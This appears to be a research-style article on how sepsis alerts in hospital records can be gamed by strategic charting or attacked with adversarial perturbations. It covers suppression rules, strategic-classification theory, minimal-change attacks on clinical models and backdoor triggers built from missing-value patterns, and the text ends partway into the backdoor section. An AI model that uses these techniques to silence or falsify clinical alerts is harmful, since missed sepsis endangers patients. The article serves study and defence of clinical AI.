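# Strategic and Adversarial Inputs to Clinical AI: Gaming Sepsis Alerts Through Documentation, and the Defences

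## How a sepsis alert reads the patient record, and where the record can be altered

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Many hospitals run software that looks for sepsis using data from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital patient record. When those data suggest that a patient has sepsis or will soon have it, the software shows a message, called a sepsis alert, on a nurse's or doctor's screen.

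Much of the data comes from people. A nurse counts breaths and types a number; a doctor orders antibiotics or enters a diagnosis. Whoever writes in the record can therefore cause or prevent an alert, with or without meaning to. A strategic input is a value, time, omission or order that someone chooses partly for its effect on the software, or on a rule that reads the record. Computer security researchers also study a more unusual threat, the adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output.

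No known study directly documents hospital staff falsifying inputs to trigger or silence a machine-learning sepsis alert. The evidence for taking the possibility seriously is indirect and comes from statistical traces in recorded vital signs, interviews with staff, experiments on models, and proven manipulation in other medical settings. How these alerts work is easier to establish, because some hospitals publish the instructions for them.

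### Sepsis, and why hospitals hurry

*Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021*, a modelling study based on hospital and death data, estimated 166 million sepsis cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths that year.

Doctors treat sepsis as an emergency because delay seems to increase the risk of death, though the evidence is weaker than that urgency suggests. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (2017) followed 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals after New York State began requiring sepsis protocols. Each extra hour before staff completed a first bundle of care (blood cultures, broad-spectrum antibiotics and a test for lactate, a blood marker of tissue distress) was associated with 4 percent higher odds of dying in hospital. Each hour's delay in antibiotics was associated with the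 same increase, but later fluids showed no clear association. The delays were not randomised, and patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise may differ from the rest in ways that statistical adjustment misses.

The current international guideline, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), calls for antimicrobials ideally within one hour when a patient has septic shock or probable sepsis, and within three hours when sepsis is only possible, there is no shock and the concern persists. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both time limits as very low. Its lead author, Hallie Prescott, was less guarded in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, saying that the faster the diagnosis and treatment, the better patients do, "period".

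*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals, which switched on a sepsis alert ward by ward in random order. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell, with an adjusted relative risk of 0.85 according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). An alert that fails to appear may therefore harm patients, at least in hospitals like those.

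### Two definitions, one of them still in the software

A consensus conference in 1991 defined sepsis by inflammation. A patient had it if an infection came with at least two of the four signs of the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, the SIRS criteria:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C;
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute;
- a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute, or a carbon dioxide pressure in the blood below 32 mm Hg;
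- a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10 percent immature cells.

Sepsis with organ dysfunction was "severe sepsis", which could progress to septic shock.

A task force of 19 specialists rejected this definition because many hospital patients meet the SIRS criteria without ever having an infection, and because in Australia and New Zealand, one in eight patients who entered intensive care with an infection and new organ failure met fewer than two of the criteria. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. It measures dysfunction with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4; a rise of two points or more as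 a consequence of infection counts as sepsis. A revised score, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025 (*Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*), but it is so far only a candidate for a future definition.

Alerts still use SIRS for practical reasons. A full SOFA score needs laboratory results. The task force offered a bedside shortcut, qSOFA, which gives one point each for a breathing rate of 22 or more, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and altered mental state. But qSOFA is less sensitive than the alternatives, as NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* notes, and the 2026 guideline prefers SIRS or an early warning score for screening. Early warning scores, such as Britain's NEWS2, add up points for abnormal vital signs and are used to decide when to escalate care. SEP-1, Medicare's quality measure for early sepsis treatment, also starts from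 SIRS, according to *Improving Compliance with the CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle* (Alexander, Sydney and colleagues, 2022).

Much sepsis screening still depends on a few simple bedside measurements. One is breathing rate, which is part of both SIRS and qSOFA. A nurse often measures it by counting breaths for half a minute with a watch.

### From the bedside to the message

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), the protocol of the Saudi trial, describes how a patient's readings lead to an alert. Vital signs went into the record every four hours, and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, every twelve. The record system was connected to the hospitals' measuring devices. The software scanned the documented values and scored them by the qSOFA rules, counting any coma score below 15 as altered mental state. Two points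 within 12 hours triggered a "possible sepsis alert".

The bedside nurse then saw the alert in her worklist and a pop-up with instructions to notify the medical team and document that a physician had received the message. The charge nurse received a visual and sound notification on a mobile device. When the physician opened the patient's file, another pop-up appeared, and the physician had to assess the patient and record whether the condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" closed the alert and silenced the system for 24 hours, and answering "no" did the same for 12 hours. If the physician chose "Remind me later" or "I am not from the primary team", the pop-up reappeared each time a physician opened the file.

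Nursing and physician managers also had a dashboard for each ward, showing the number of alerts, the shares that nurses had passed on and physicians had assessed, and how long each step took. Reports went out every two weeks. In a patient who already had low blood pressure, recording a breathing rate of 22 instead of 21 therefore led to a phone call, a bedside assessment, two entries in the record and a data point on the managers' dashboard.

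The times entered in the record matter as much as the values. If a nurse takes a reading at eight, writes it on paper and types it in at ten, the software cannot act on it before ten, whatever time she enters beside the number. Alert rules also cover a fixed window, so a value timed outside it does not count towards the total.

### Rules and learned models

The Saudi alert is rule-based, so anyone who knows the rule can work out what it will do. The same is true of an older emergency department tool in *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis*. It fires on two SIRS criteria plus one sign of organ dysfunction (low blood pressure, low blood oxygen or a lactate above 2 mmol/L), or on two signs of organ dysfunction alone. Rules of this kind respond only to whether a value crosses its threshold. Moving a breathing rate from 20 to 21 can therefore change whether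 the alert fires, but moving it from 21 to 35 has no further effect.

A machine-learning alert replaces the count with a risk score, which a model has learned to compute from earlier patients' records. The best-known current example is the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins University. Bayesian Health (2026), which sells it, announced in May that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the system, the first such clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, the system can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. MLO's *Bayesian Health's AI sepsis monitor receives FDA clearance* quotes the company's claim that the system weighs the patient's changing state across all types of data "rather than triggering on episodic rules".

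That is a vendor's description, but the contrast is real, and it makes the result harder to influence in one way and easier in another. In a learned model, the effect of one changed number usually depends on the others, so a nurse at the bedside has little chance of knowing that recording a breathing rate of 20 instead of 22 will keep the score below the alert threshold. But such a model may use far more of the record, which gives more places where an entry can shift the score. Some models even use antibiotic orders, which makes a doctor's own suspicion an input. Even with continuous monitoring, if a ward records breathing rates every four hours, the model gets a new one only every four hours. There is usually still a cut-off score above which a message appears.

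### Ways to change an input

The simplest way to alter the record is to enter a number other than the one measured. A subtler way is to choose among true readings. A nurse who sees heart rates of 88, 93 and 96 within a few minutes can honestly record any of them, but only 88 fails to meet the SIRS heart rate criterion.

Omitting data can also prevent an alert. If nobody orders a lactate test, a rule that counts abnormal values has no result to count, so the effect is the same as a normal result. Delaying an entry prevents the alert until the entry arrives, and perhaps for longer if other abnormal values are by then too old for the rule to count.

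The remaining route is through an alert's suppression rules, the conditions under which the software withholds a message it would otherwise send. Many of these conditions are themselves entries in the record, so the alert can be suppressed without changing the vital signs. UCLA Health's *ED Nurses—Sepsis BPA* (2017), a one-page tip sheet for emergency nurses, is unusually explicit about its rules. The alert fires for an adult with two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction in the last six hours, provided that no earlier sepsis screen was positive. It is a "hard stop", which the nurse must answer before going on, and each answer has a different consequence. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), for inpatient nurses in an American health system, describes longer suppression periods, several of which are tied to ready-made sets of orders called PowerPlans.

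| Entry or event | Source | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse answers "Will Re-Screen" | UCLA Health | No repeat for 2 hours |
| Nurse answers "Severe Sepsis Bundle in Progress" | UCLA Health | No repeat for 6 hours |
| Nurse answers "Will Notify Primary RN" | UCLA Health | No silence; the alert keeps firing |
| Lactate, blood culture, broad-spectrum antibiotic and intravenous fluid, all at least ordered within 6 hours | UCLA Health | No alert |
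| A sepsis alert has already fired | Northern Light Health | No new sepsis alert for 48 hours, unless the patient progresses to shock |
| Cardiac surgery order set | Northern Light Health | Sepsis Advisor silent for 48 hours |
| Labour and delivery order set | Northern Light Health | Sepsis Advisor silent for 8 hours |
| Stroke, heart attack, trauma and many post-operative order sets | Northern Light Health | Sepsis Advisor silent for 4 hours |
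| Palliative care or hypothermia order set | Northern Light Health | Sepsis Advisor permanently silent |

Most of these rules make clinical sense. Surgery alone raises heart rate and white cell count, and a team that has already started treatment gains nothing from another pop-up. But at UCLA an order was enough to stop the alert, whether or not anyone had given the drug, and the tip sheet does not say that the "bundle in progress" button required evidence that treatment had begun. Under Northern Light's 48-hour rule, one alert can suppress the next. If a false alarm fires on Monday morning and the patient develops sepsis on Tuesday, no new sepsis message appears unless the sepsis progresses to shock.

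Staff can also clear alerts directly. The emergency department edition of Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) tells them to "Complete Events" to remove alerts as needed, though a new trigger makes the event visible again. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes a yellow icon that marks suspected severe sepsis in intensive care at the Mayo Clinic. Clinicians can switch the icon off by hand, or switch it on when the software has missed a case.

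Tip sheets show what an entry does, but not whether anybody makes it for that reason, and one survey suggests that many doctors don't know the rules well enough to do so. At Penn State's medical centre, a doctor could dismiss the alert by recording a reason, such as a suspected non-infectious cause or recent surgery. Recording a reason also suppressed the alert for a time, but the screen did not indicate this. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, found that 36 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert were unaware of the options to suppress it. Only 13.7 percent of the trainees invited had responded, so the exact share is unreliable, but some of the 36 may well have suppressed alerts without knowing it.

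### One patient, two breaths a minute

A hypothetical patient has a heart rate of 104, a breathing rate of 22, a normal temperature, a normal white cell count and a raised creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail). The hospital's alert requires two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction, and the raised creatinine counts as that sign. The heart rate is above 90 and the breathing rate is above 20, so both SIRS criteria are met and the alert fires.

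If the nurse records a breathing rate of 20 instead, the alert does not fire. The criterion requires a rate above 20, so heart rate is the only SIRS criterion met. The creatinine is as high as before, but this rule requires two SIRS criteria as well as organ dysfunction.

The gap between those numbers is small in practice. A nurse who counts for 30 seconds and doubles the result gets 22 from eleven breaths and 20 from ten. If she counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four, she gets 20 or 24 for the same patient, never 22, and whether the alert fires depends on when in a breath she started timing.

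The effect of the change also depends on the software's exact criteria. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis*, in its 2025 update, sets the breathing criterion at 20 *or more*, so software built to that wording would still fire at a recorded 20. The older emergency department tool does not count creatinine, so with normal blood pressure, oxygen and lactate it would not fire at either value. The qSOFA rule would give one point for a rate of 22 and none for 20, and neither is enough for an alert. The second criterion would also still be met if another nurse had recorded 24 three hours earlier and the software had a look-back window that accepted any qualifying value from the last six hours. Under a rule like that, a single high reading can help trigger the alert, but preventing it takes a run of low ones.

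Even if the alert stays silent in this case, the patient can have sepsis by the current definition, published by Singer and colleagues. A creatinine between 2.0 and 3.4 mg/dL adds two SOFA points. That is enough to meet the definition if the patient has a suspected infection, had healthy kidneys before and has no better explanation for the rise. The definition does not use breathing rate.

### The same entry for different reasons

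In the example, the recorded value is 20. A nurse may have counted 22 and typed 20 to keep the alert from firing, which is deliberate falsification. Or she may have counted twice, got 22 and 20, and kept the lower figure because the patient looked well and the doctor was busy. This is selective recording, in which the number is true but she chose it partly for strategic reasons.

The nurse may also not have been thinking about the alert. Some people record a respiratory rate of 20 for nearly every patient whose breathing looks normal, out of habit, and would do so even if the hospital had no sepsis software. Or she may have miscounted or typed another patient's figure. These inputs are wrong but not strategic, and they can silence an alert just as effectively. In a hostile attack, an intruder or an insider with a grudge changes the value to harm the patient or the hospital. An attacker who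 has access to the data and knows the model could compute the smallest change that works, which no nurse could do at the bedside.

The record does not show intent, so a single entry of 20 cannot establish which of these happened. A strategic entry can also be honest. Of the 67 Penn State trainees who found the sepsis tools unhelpful, three quarters complained of alerts on patients who were not septic. A doctor who sincerely thinks the fever is post-operative, and records that reason partly to dismiss the alert, has made a strategic entry that may also be correct.

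Staff may also want an alert to fire. The 2026 guideline suggests a "code sepsis" protocol in which a positive screen brings a team to the bedside, and in the Saudi trial an alert required a physician to assess the patient and record a conclusion. Either response would help a nurse who is worried about a patient and cannot get a doctor to come. At the Mayo Clinic, clinicians can openly turn the icon on themselves. Where that option doesn't exist, a nurse could get much the same result by recording a borderline count of 20 as 22, out of concern for the patient.

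## What theory predicts about when staff will alter an input

A single entry of 20 cannot show intent, but thousands of entries might, if strategic recording leaves a pattern that habit and error would not. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, predicts such a pattern. It studies people who know the rule used to classify them and change their data to get the result they want.

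*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model as a game with two moves. First, a designer publishes a rule, f. Then a person whose true data are x presents the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f(x′) is the value of the rule's verdict to that person and c(x, x′) is the cost of presenting x′ when the truth is x. The designer wants verdicts that are correct for the original x. The paper's opening example is school admissions. The number of books in the parents' house predicts success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones.

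On a ward, the designer is whoever sets the alert's criteria. The breathing rate the nurse counted is x, and the rate she types is x′. If she wants to avoid an alert, f(x′) is high when no alert fires and low when one does. The cost c covers the risk of discovery, her unease and the effort of making the rest of the chart consistent with x′.

### Ten minutes against four

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the alert fires if the recorded breathing rate is above 20. Avoiding it saves the nurse 10 minutes. Each breath per minute by which she alters the count costs her the equivalent of 4 minutes. (Both figures are invented.)

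| True rate | Cost of recording 20 | Net gain | What she records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | none needed | 20 |
| 21 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 22 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 23 | 12 | −2 | 23 |

She never goes below 20, because entering 19 would lose her another 4 minutes and gain nothing. If a ward had 100 patients at each rate from 18 to 25 and every nurse reasoned this way, the record would show 300 entries of 20, none of 21 or 22, and the usual 100 at 23. The model's testable prediction is therefore an excess of entries just inside the threshold and a gap just outside it. A nurse who wants a doctor to come would instead turn 19 and 20 into 21, so on a ward with both kinds of nurse the effects would partly cancel out.

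Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that the jump does not depend on the particular numbers. When fully informed, rational people respond to a yes-or-no rule, either their data stay unchanged or a jump appears, even if changing the data is harder for some people than for others. They mostly failed to find such jumps in real data. Lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cut-off for prime-rate loans, yet scores in a 2003 dataset show no jump there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star, although restaurants have a motive to plant fake reviews there.

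The exception was New York's high school exit exams, which teachers graded. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to score 65, the lowest passing score, as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. These jumps at the passing score disappeared after the state reformed grading. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute the jumps to teachers' perfect information about the rule and perfect control over the score, which borrowers and restaurants lack.

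When an alert is rule-based, a nurse who types in a breathing rate is in much the same position as those teachers if she knows the threshold. She has less control over a heart rate that a monitor sends straight to the record. With a learned model, no single breathing rate sets off the alert in every patient, so the theory gives no reason to expect recorded rates to cluster at any one value.

The prediction also depends on whether the burden of a false entry grows with the size of the change. If the burden equals 4 minutes of work whatever the size, the nurse also alters readings of 23 and 30, and she has no reason to enter 20 rather than 16, which is no more burdensome and looks more normal. This kind of falsification leaves no spike at the threshold, so a smooth distribution cannot rule it out. A spike at 20 does not prove strategy either, because habit and doubled half-minute counts can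 also produce one. Researchers who measure effects at the threshold therefore need a comparison, such as records from the same ward before the hospital switched the alert on.

### Lowering the threshold, or hiding it

A designer who expects nurses to lower the recorded rate can allow for it. In the example, nurses will take off at most two breaths, so the hospital could lower the trigger from "above 20" to "above 18". A strategic nurse whose patient breathes at 21 would now have to record 18 to silence the alert, at a cost of 12, so she records the true rate and the alert fires. If the true rate is 20, she records 18 at a cost of 8, and the alert stays silent. Among strategic nurses, the alert now fires exactly when the true rate is above 20, as the original criterion intended.

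Under the new threshold, a nurse who honestly records a true 19 or 20 gets an alert for a patient who does not meet the original criterion, and loses 10 minutes. She could get the correct result only by recording a lower number. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average effort that people who deserve the favourable result would need to get it. Here it rises from zero under the old threshold to 4 minutes for a true 19 and 8 for a true 20. They proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, any accuracy a designer gains by tightening the rule against gaming also raises the burden, and they recommend weighing the two when choosing a threshold. In a hospital the burden could be heavy, because the lower trigger would also produce an alert for every patient whose nurse writes 20 from habit.

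How far to move the threshold depends on how well people calculate their response to it. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' alternative model, each person tries to satisfy a slightly wrong version of the rule, so the best threshold is less strict than it would be if everyone calculated perfectly.

Hardt and colleagues doubted that a rule would stay secret, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the results. Nurses, for example, see which of their patients set off alerts. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) modelled people who estimate a hidden rule from other people's results and respond to their estimate. They define the "price of opacity" as the designer's error when people rely on such estimates minus the error when everyone knows the rule. This difference can be large even when the estimate is nearly right, because altered data cluster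 near the threshold, where a small mistake can change the classification.

For example, under the lowered trigger, a nurse who wrongly believes that the rule is "above 19" leaves a true 19 alone and changes a true 20 to 19, and gets a needless alert both times. If she had known the rule, she would have recorded 18 and avoided both alerts. Secrecy can sometimes help the designer instead. But in Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan data, it could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections to learn from. An agency nurse on her first shift might be in a similar position. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) extends the argument to rules that change over time and finds that hiding the current rule from people who learn from past ones can increase the number of mistakes a designer must allow for.

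### Gaming and improvement

People can also respond to a rule by changing what it is meant to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can reward real change rather than faking. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose that an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. Study then raises either mark more slowly than dishonesty does. But matching the effect of one hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, so a teacher who weights the marks properly can make study the best use of the time. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, 40 minutes of dishonesty in total would match it, and no grading scheme that rewards higher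 marks could lead the student to spend all the time studying.

Like studying, which can raise several scores at once, treating sepsis can lower heart rate, temperature and breathing rate together, while a nurse has to falsify each number separately. But typing three false numbers takes less than a minute, and treatment takes hours. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, no reweighting of the vital signs could make treatment the quicker way to silence the alert, so whatever keeps a nurse from falsifying them has to come from outside the scoring rule.

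Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by what each one causes. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true outcome, while improvement changes both. Recording a false breathing rate is gaming, whereas giving antibiotics that clear an infection is improvement. Under this definition, staff can game an alert even when every entry is true. For example, paracetamol can bring a temperature of 38.4°C down to 37.6°C, which removes one SIRS criterion but leaves the infection in place. If a nurse gives the drug because of the alert and accurately records the new temperature, this is gaming.

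One proposed defence is to base rules on the causes of an outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that such rules can stay accurate after people adapt to them, because changing a cause also changes the outcome. Sepsis alerts can make little use of this defence. Fever and fast breathing are useful for detecting sepsis because they are effects of it. A weakened immune system makes sepsis more likely, but it does not show that a patient began to deteriorate this morning.

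### When the altered data come back

Developers retrain learned models on newer records, which the alert has by then influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of predictions that change the data they are about. The paper uses D(θ) for the data that arise when a model with settings θ is in use, and judges the model on those data rather than on the older data it learned from. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on its own D(θ) produces the same model. Strategic classification is the special case in which the data change because people adapt their inputs to the model.

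A simple learned alert might go through the following cycle. It learns from honest records that risk rises above 20 breaths a minute. Nurses begin to record 21 and 22 as 20. Doctors later diagnose sepsis in some of those patients, so the retrained model rates 20 as riskier and starts to alert there, and nurses begin to write 19 or 18 instead. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the data shift only mildly when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, it may never settle. For hard thresholds, Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that the standard model, which assumes people calculate their best response perfectly, has no stable points once any randomly chosen fraction of people do not respond strategically. On a real ward, some nurses surely record what they count.

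Honest staff also change the data when they act on a prediction. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. A model can therefore look less accurate the more useful it is. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* discusses a similar problem with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning alert for emergency departments, whose alerts may prompt action for patients who never develop sepsis. Retraining has to take account of that.

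The two effects can bias a retrained model in opposite directions. Shaved entries make a rate of 20 look more dangerous than it is, while successful treatment makes real warning signs look harmless. A developer who sees only that accuracy has fallen cannot tell which effect has occurred.

### Whose harm, and whose judgement

In the admissions and lending examples, people alter their own data for their own benefit. A nurse who silences an alert saves her own time, but the patient bears much of the harm if sepsis goes unnoticed. If she cares about the patient, that harm also counts against altering the record. Suppose she gives it the same weight as 3 minutes of her time. Recording 22 as 20 then has a total downside of 11 minutes and is no longer worthwhile, but recording 21 as 20 has a downside of 7 minutes and is still worthwhile. She stops altering anything once her concern reaches 6 minutes.

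A staff member's concern will depend on how ill the patient looks. The theory therefore predicts that staff will alter inputs mostly for patients who look well, including the few with unsuspected sepsis, who have the most to gain from an alert.

An alteration can also help and harm the same person. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that an inflated score in New York raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10.

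The standard model assumes that people want a favourable verdict whether or not it is correct, so it fits worst when the nurse is trying to get the right answer. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) drop that assumption in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. In one of their models, each person has a private, fallible opinion about the right answer and alters the data so that the system's output will match that opinion. They call incentives aligned if some rule makes fewer errors on the altered data than the best rule makes on the unaltered data.

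Suppose that 20 of 100 borderline patients have sepsis and the alert cannot tell them from the other 80. The alert makes 80 errors if it always fires and 20 if it never does. If nurses judge nine in ten of each group correctly and adjust the recorded breathing rate to match, the alert fires wrongly for 8 patients and misses 2, for a total of 10 errors. The nurses' changes make the alert more accurate, and the case meets Levanon and Rosenfeld's definition of aligned incentives.

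But the definition counts a needless alert and a missed case of sepsis as equal errors, and a rule that always fired would have missed nobody. Levanon and Rosenfeld also assume the designer knows people's private opinions when training the system, and they tested the idea on synthetic data and simulated shoppers, not in hospitals. A hospital that uses an alert as a second check on the nurse's judgement could also object that the alert cannot catch her mistakes if it depends on a number she chose to fit her opinion.

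## Experiments that alter inputs to see whether clinical models fail

A nurse who wants to silence a machine-learning alert usually cannot tell which number to change, but researchers have written programs that search a patient's record for a small change that reverses a model's output. Most experiments with these programs target models that predict death or kidney injury from stored hospital data. Experiments on sepsis alerts are hard to find, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

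### How the search works

In an invented example, a simple model adds 0.10 for each breath a minute above 20, 0.04 for each heartbeat a minute above 90, and 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate above 2. An alert fires if the total is above 1.3. A patient with a breathing rate of 26, a heart rate of 105 and a lactate of 3.0 scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7. Silencing the alert means cutting the score by 0.4, which requires lowering the breathing rate entered by 4 breaths a minute, the heart rate by 10 beats a minute, or the lactate by 0.8 mmol/L.

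To compare changes in different units, researchers usually divide each change by that variable's range in the data. If breathing rates span 30 breaths, heart rates 100 beats and lactates 10 mmol/L, the three changes are 13, 10 and 8 percent of their ranges. A search for the smallest change would alter the lactate.

In a white-box attack, the researcher can see inside the model and calculate how much the score would move if each input changed slightly. In the simple model, these amounts are the three weights, which are the same for every patient. In a neural network, they differ between patients and shift as the inputs change, so the program alters the inputs slightly, recalculates and repeats until the output flips. In a black-box attack, the researcher can only run the model, so the program submits many altered copies of the record and compares the results.

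Testing a model with adversarial inputs differs from testing it with ordinary mistakes. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* lists eight kinds of robustness and counts adversarial attacks separately from altered inputs and missing data. A model can tolerate careless charting and still fail under attack, because random typing errors in several fields partly cancel out, whereas a computed perturbation pushes the score in the same direction in every field it changes.

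### Small changes to intensive-care records

In an early experiment, *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) reasoned that staff should take particular care over any measurement in which a small error can reverse a prediction. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at one American hospital. Each of their 37,559 records tracked six vital signs and 13 laboratory results over 48 hours. About 11 percent of the records were of patients who died.

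The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes the hourly data in order and carries information forward from each hour to the next. It predicted death in hospital fairly well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 91 percent of the time.

For each record that the model had classified correctly, the attack program looked for an altered version that minimised

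(lead of the current verdict over the opposite one) + λ × (sum of all changes).

The first term reaches zero when the prediction is about to flip. The second is a penalty that keeps the changes few and small, and λ sets its strength. At each step the program also cancels any change smaller than λ, so most cells keep their original values. The researchers wanted few changes because altering many fields at once could create signs of a disease the patient never had. But the fewer cells the program alters, the more it has to change each one.

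Sun and colleagues altered about 27 of the 912 cells in a grid (about 3 percent), none by more than 15 percent of its range. This made more than half of the correctly predicted survivors look likely to die. The opposite attack, which makes a dying patient look like a survivor, was harder, and it more closely resembles silencing an alert.

The researchers ranked the 19 measurements by how susceptible they were in each direction. The table gives ten of them.

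| Measurement | Rank when survivors are made to look likely to die | Rank when dying patients are made to look like survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 1 | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 2 | 9 |
| Creatinine | 5 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 7 | 15 |
| Breathing rate | 11 | 11 |
| Oxygen saturation | 13 | 12 |
| Lactate | 16 | 3 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 17 | 10 |
| Temperature | 18 | 19 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 19 | 7 |

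Laboratory results took the top six places in both directions. The vital signs that nurses record ranked lower, with temperature at or near the bottom. Small differences in rank mean little because one extreme case can raise the score, which is the largest change made in any patient multiplied by the share of patients in whom the program changed that cell. A sepsis model may depend more on temperature and breathing rate than this mortality model did.

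The model was generally most susceptible to changes in recent hours, but for breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium, the most susceptible hours tended to be earlier when the program made survivors look likely to die. The hour could also determine which way a change pushed the prediction, in a way nobody at the bedside could guess. In two sample patients, overstating sodium about eight hours before the prediction pushed the model towards "alive", while overstating it at the last hour could push it towards "dead".

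The program could also change inputs in ways that staff cannot. Sun and colleagues filled gaps in the grid with the patient's average, and laboratories rarely measure sodium every hour, so many cells probably held values that nobody had measured. The program could change the sodium value for 3 a.m. alone, even if nobody drew blood that night. Someone who altered a real result would also change the average, and therefore every hour filled in with it.

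### Plausible codes, without access to the model

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked models it treated as black boxes by changing diagnosis and drug codes instead of measurements. The records came from 77,809 patients at a university medical centre, with an average of 66 codes per patient. The models estimated the time until acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Statisticians call these survival models even when the event is not death.

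The program could remove each code, replace it or add a related one. A related code had to belong to the same group in a standard medical classification and appear in at least 75 percent of records that contained the original code. The second condition was needed because neighbouring codes can contradict each other. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes are close together in the classification, but almost no patient has both. A separate neural network then measured the similarity between the altered record and the original, which had to be at least 0.90.

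The researchers measured the damage with the concordance index, the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of risk. The index is 1 for perfect ordering and 0.5 for guessing. One model, DeepSurv, fell from 0.69 to 0.06, so it put nearly every pair in the wrong order. Random changes to the codes reduced its score only to 0.56.

That near-total reversal overstates what an outsider could do. The program used the patients' real outcomes, including who developed kidney injury and when, to decide which way to push each prediction. About 84 percent of the patients had no recorded kidney injury, so the program could reverse the order of many pairs just by making this group look more urgent and the others less so. In a test restricted to patients with a known date of injury, DeepSurv's index fell from 0.55, which is barely better than guessing, to 0.41. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues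 consider this test similar to a real attack, in which the attacker would know which patients are the most urgent.

The plausibility limits also allowed large changes. In one example, the program altered 11 of a patient's 44 codes, and the predicted time to kidney injury fell by 28 percent. It added heart attack more often than any other diagnosis, in about 12 percent of adversarial attacks. That code may fit statistically with the rest of a heart patient's record, but the patient's doctor would probably notice that the diagnosis was false.

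Recent entries were the main target, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment. About three quarters of the added drug codes went into the last of five visits, although that visit also held 34 of the example patient's 44 codes.

### Backdoors in the pattern of missing values

Other attacks target the training data. In a backdoor attack, someone inserts altered records that teach the model to associate a hidden pattern, called the trigger, with an output the attacker has chosen. The trained model works normally unless a record contains the trigger.

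*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the pattern of missing measurements as the trigger. Many clinical models receive a marker with each value that shows whether someone measured it or the software filled it in. Developers include these markers because gaps in a record can indicate how ill a patient is. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) tested the markers in models that predict death, length of stay and sepsis, so a sepsis model could in principle have the same weakness.

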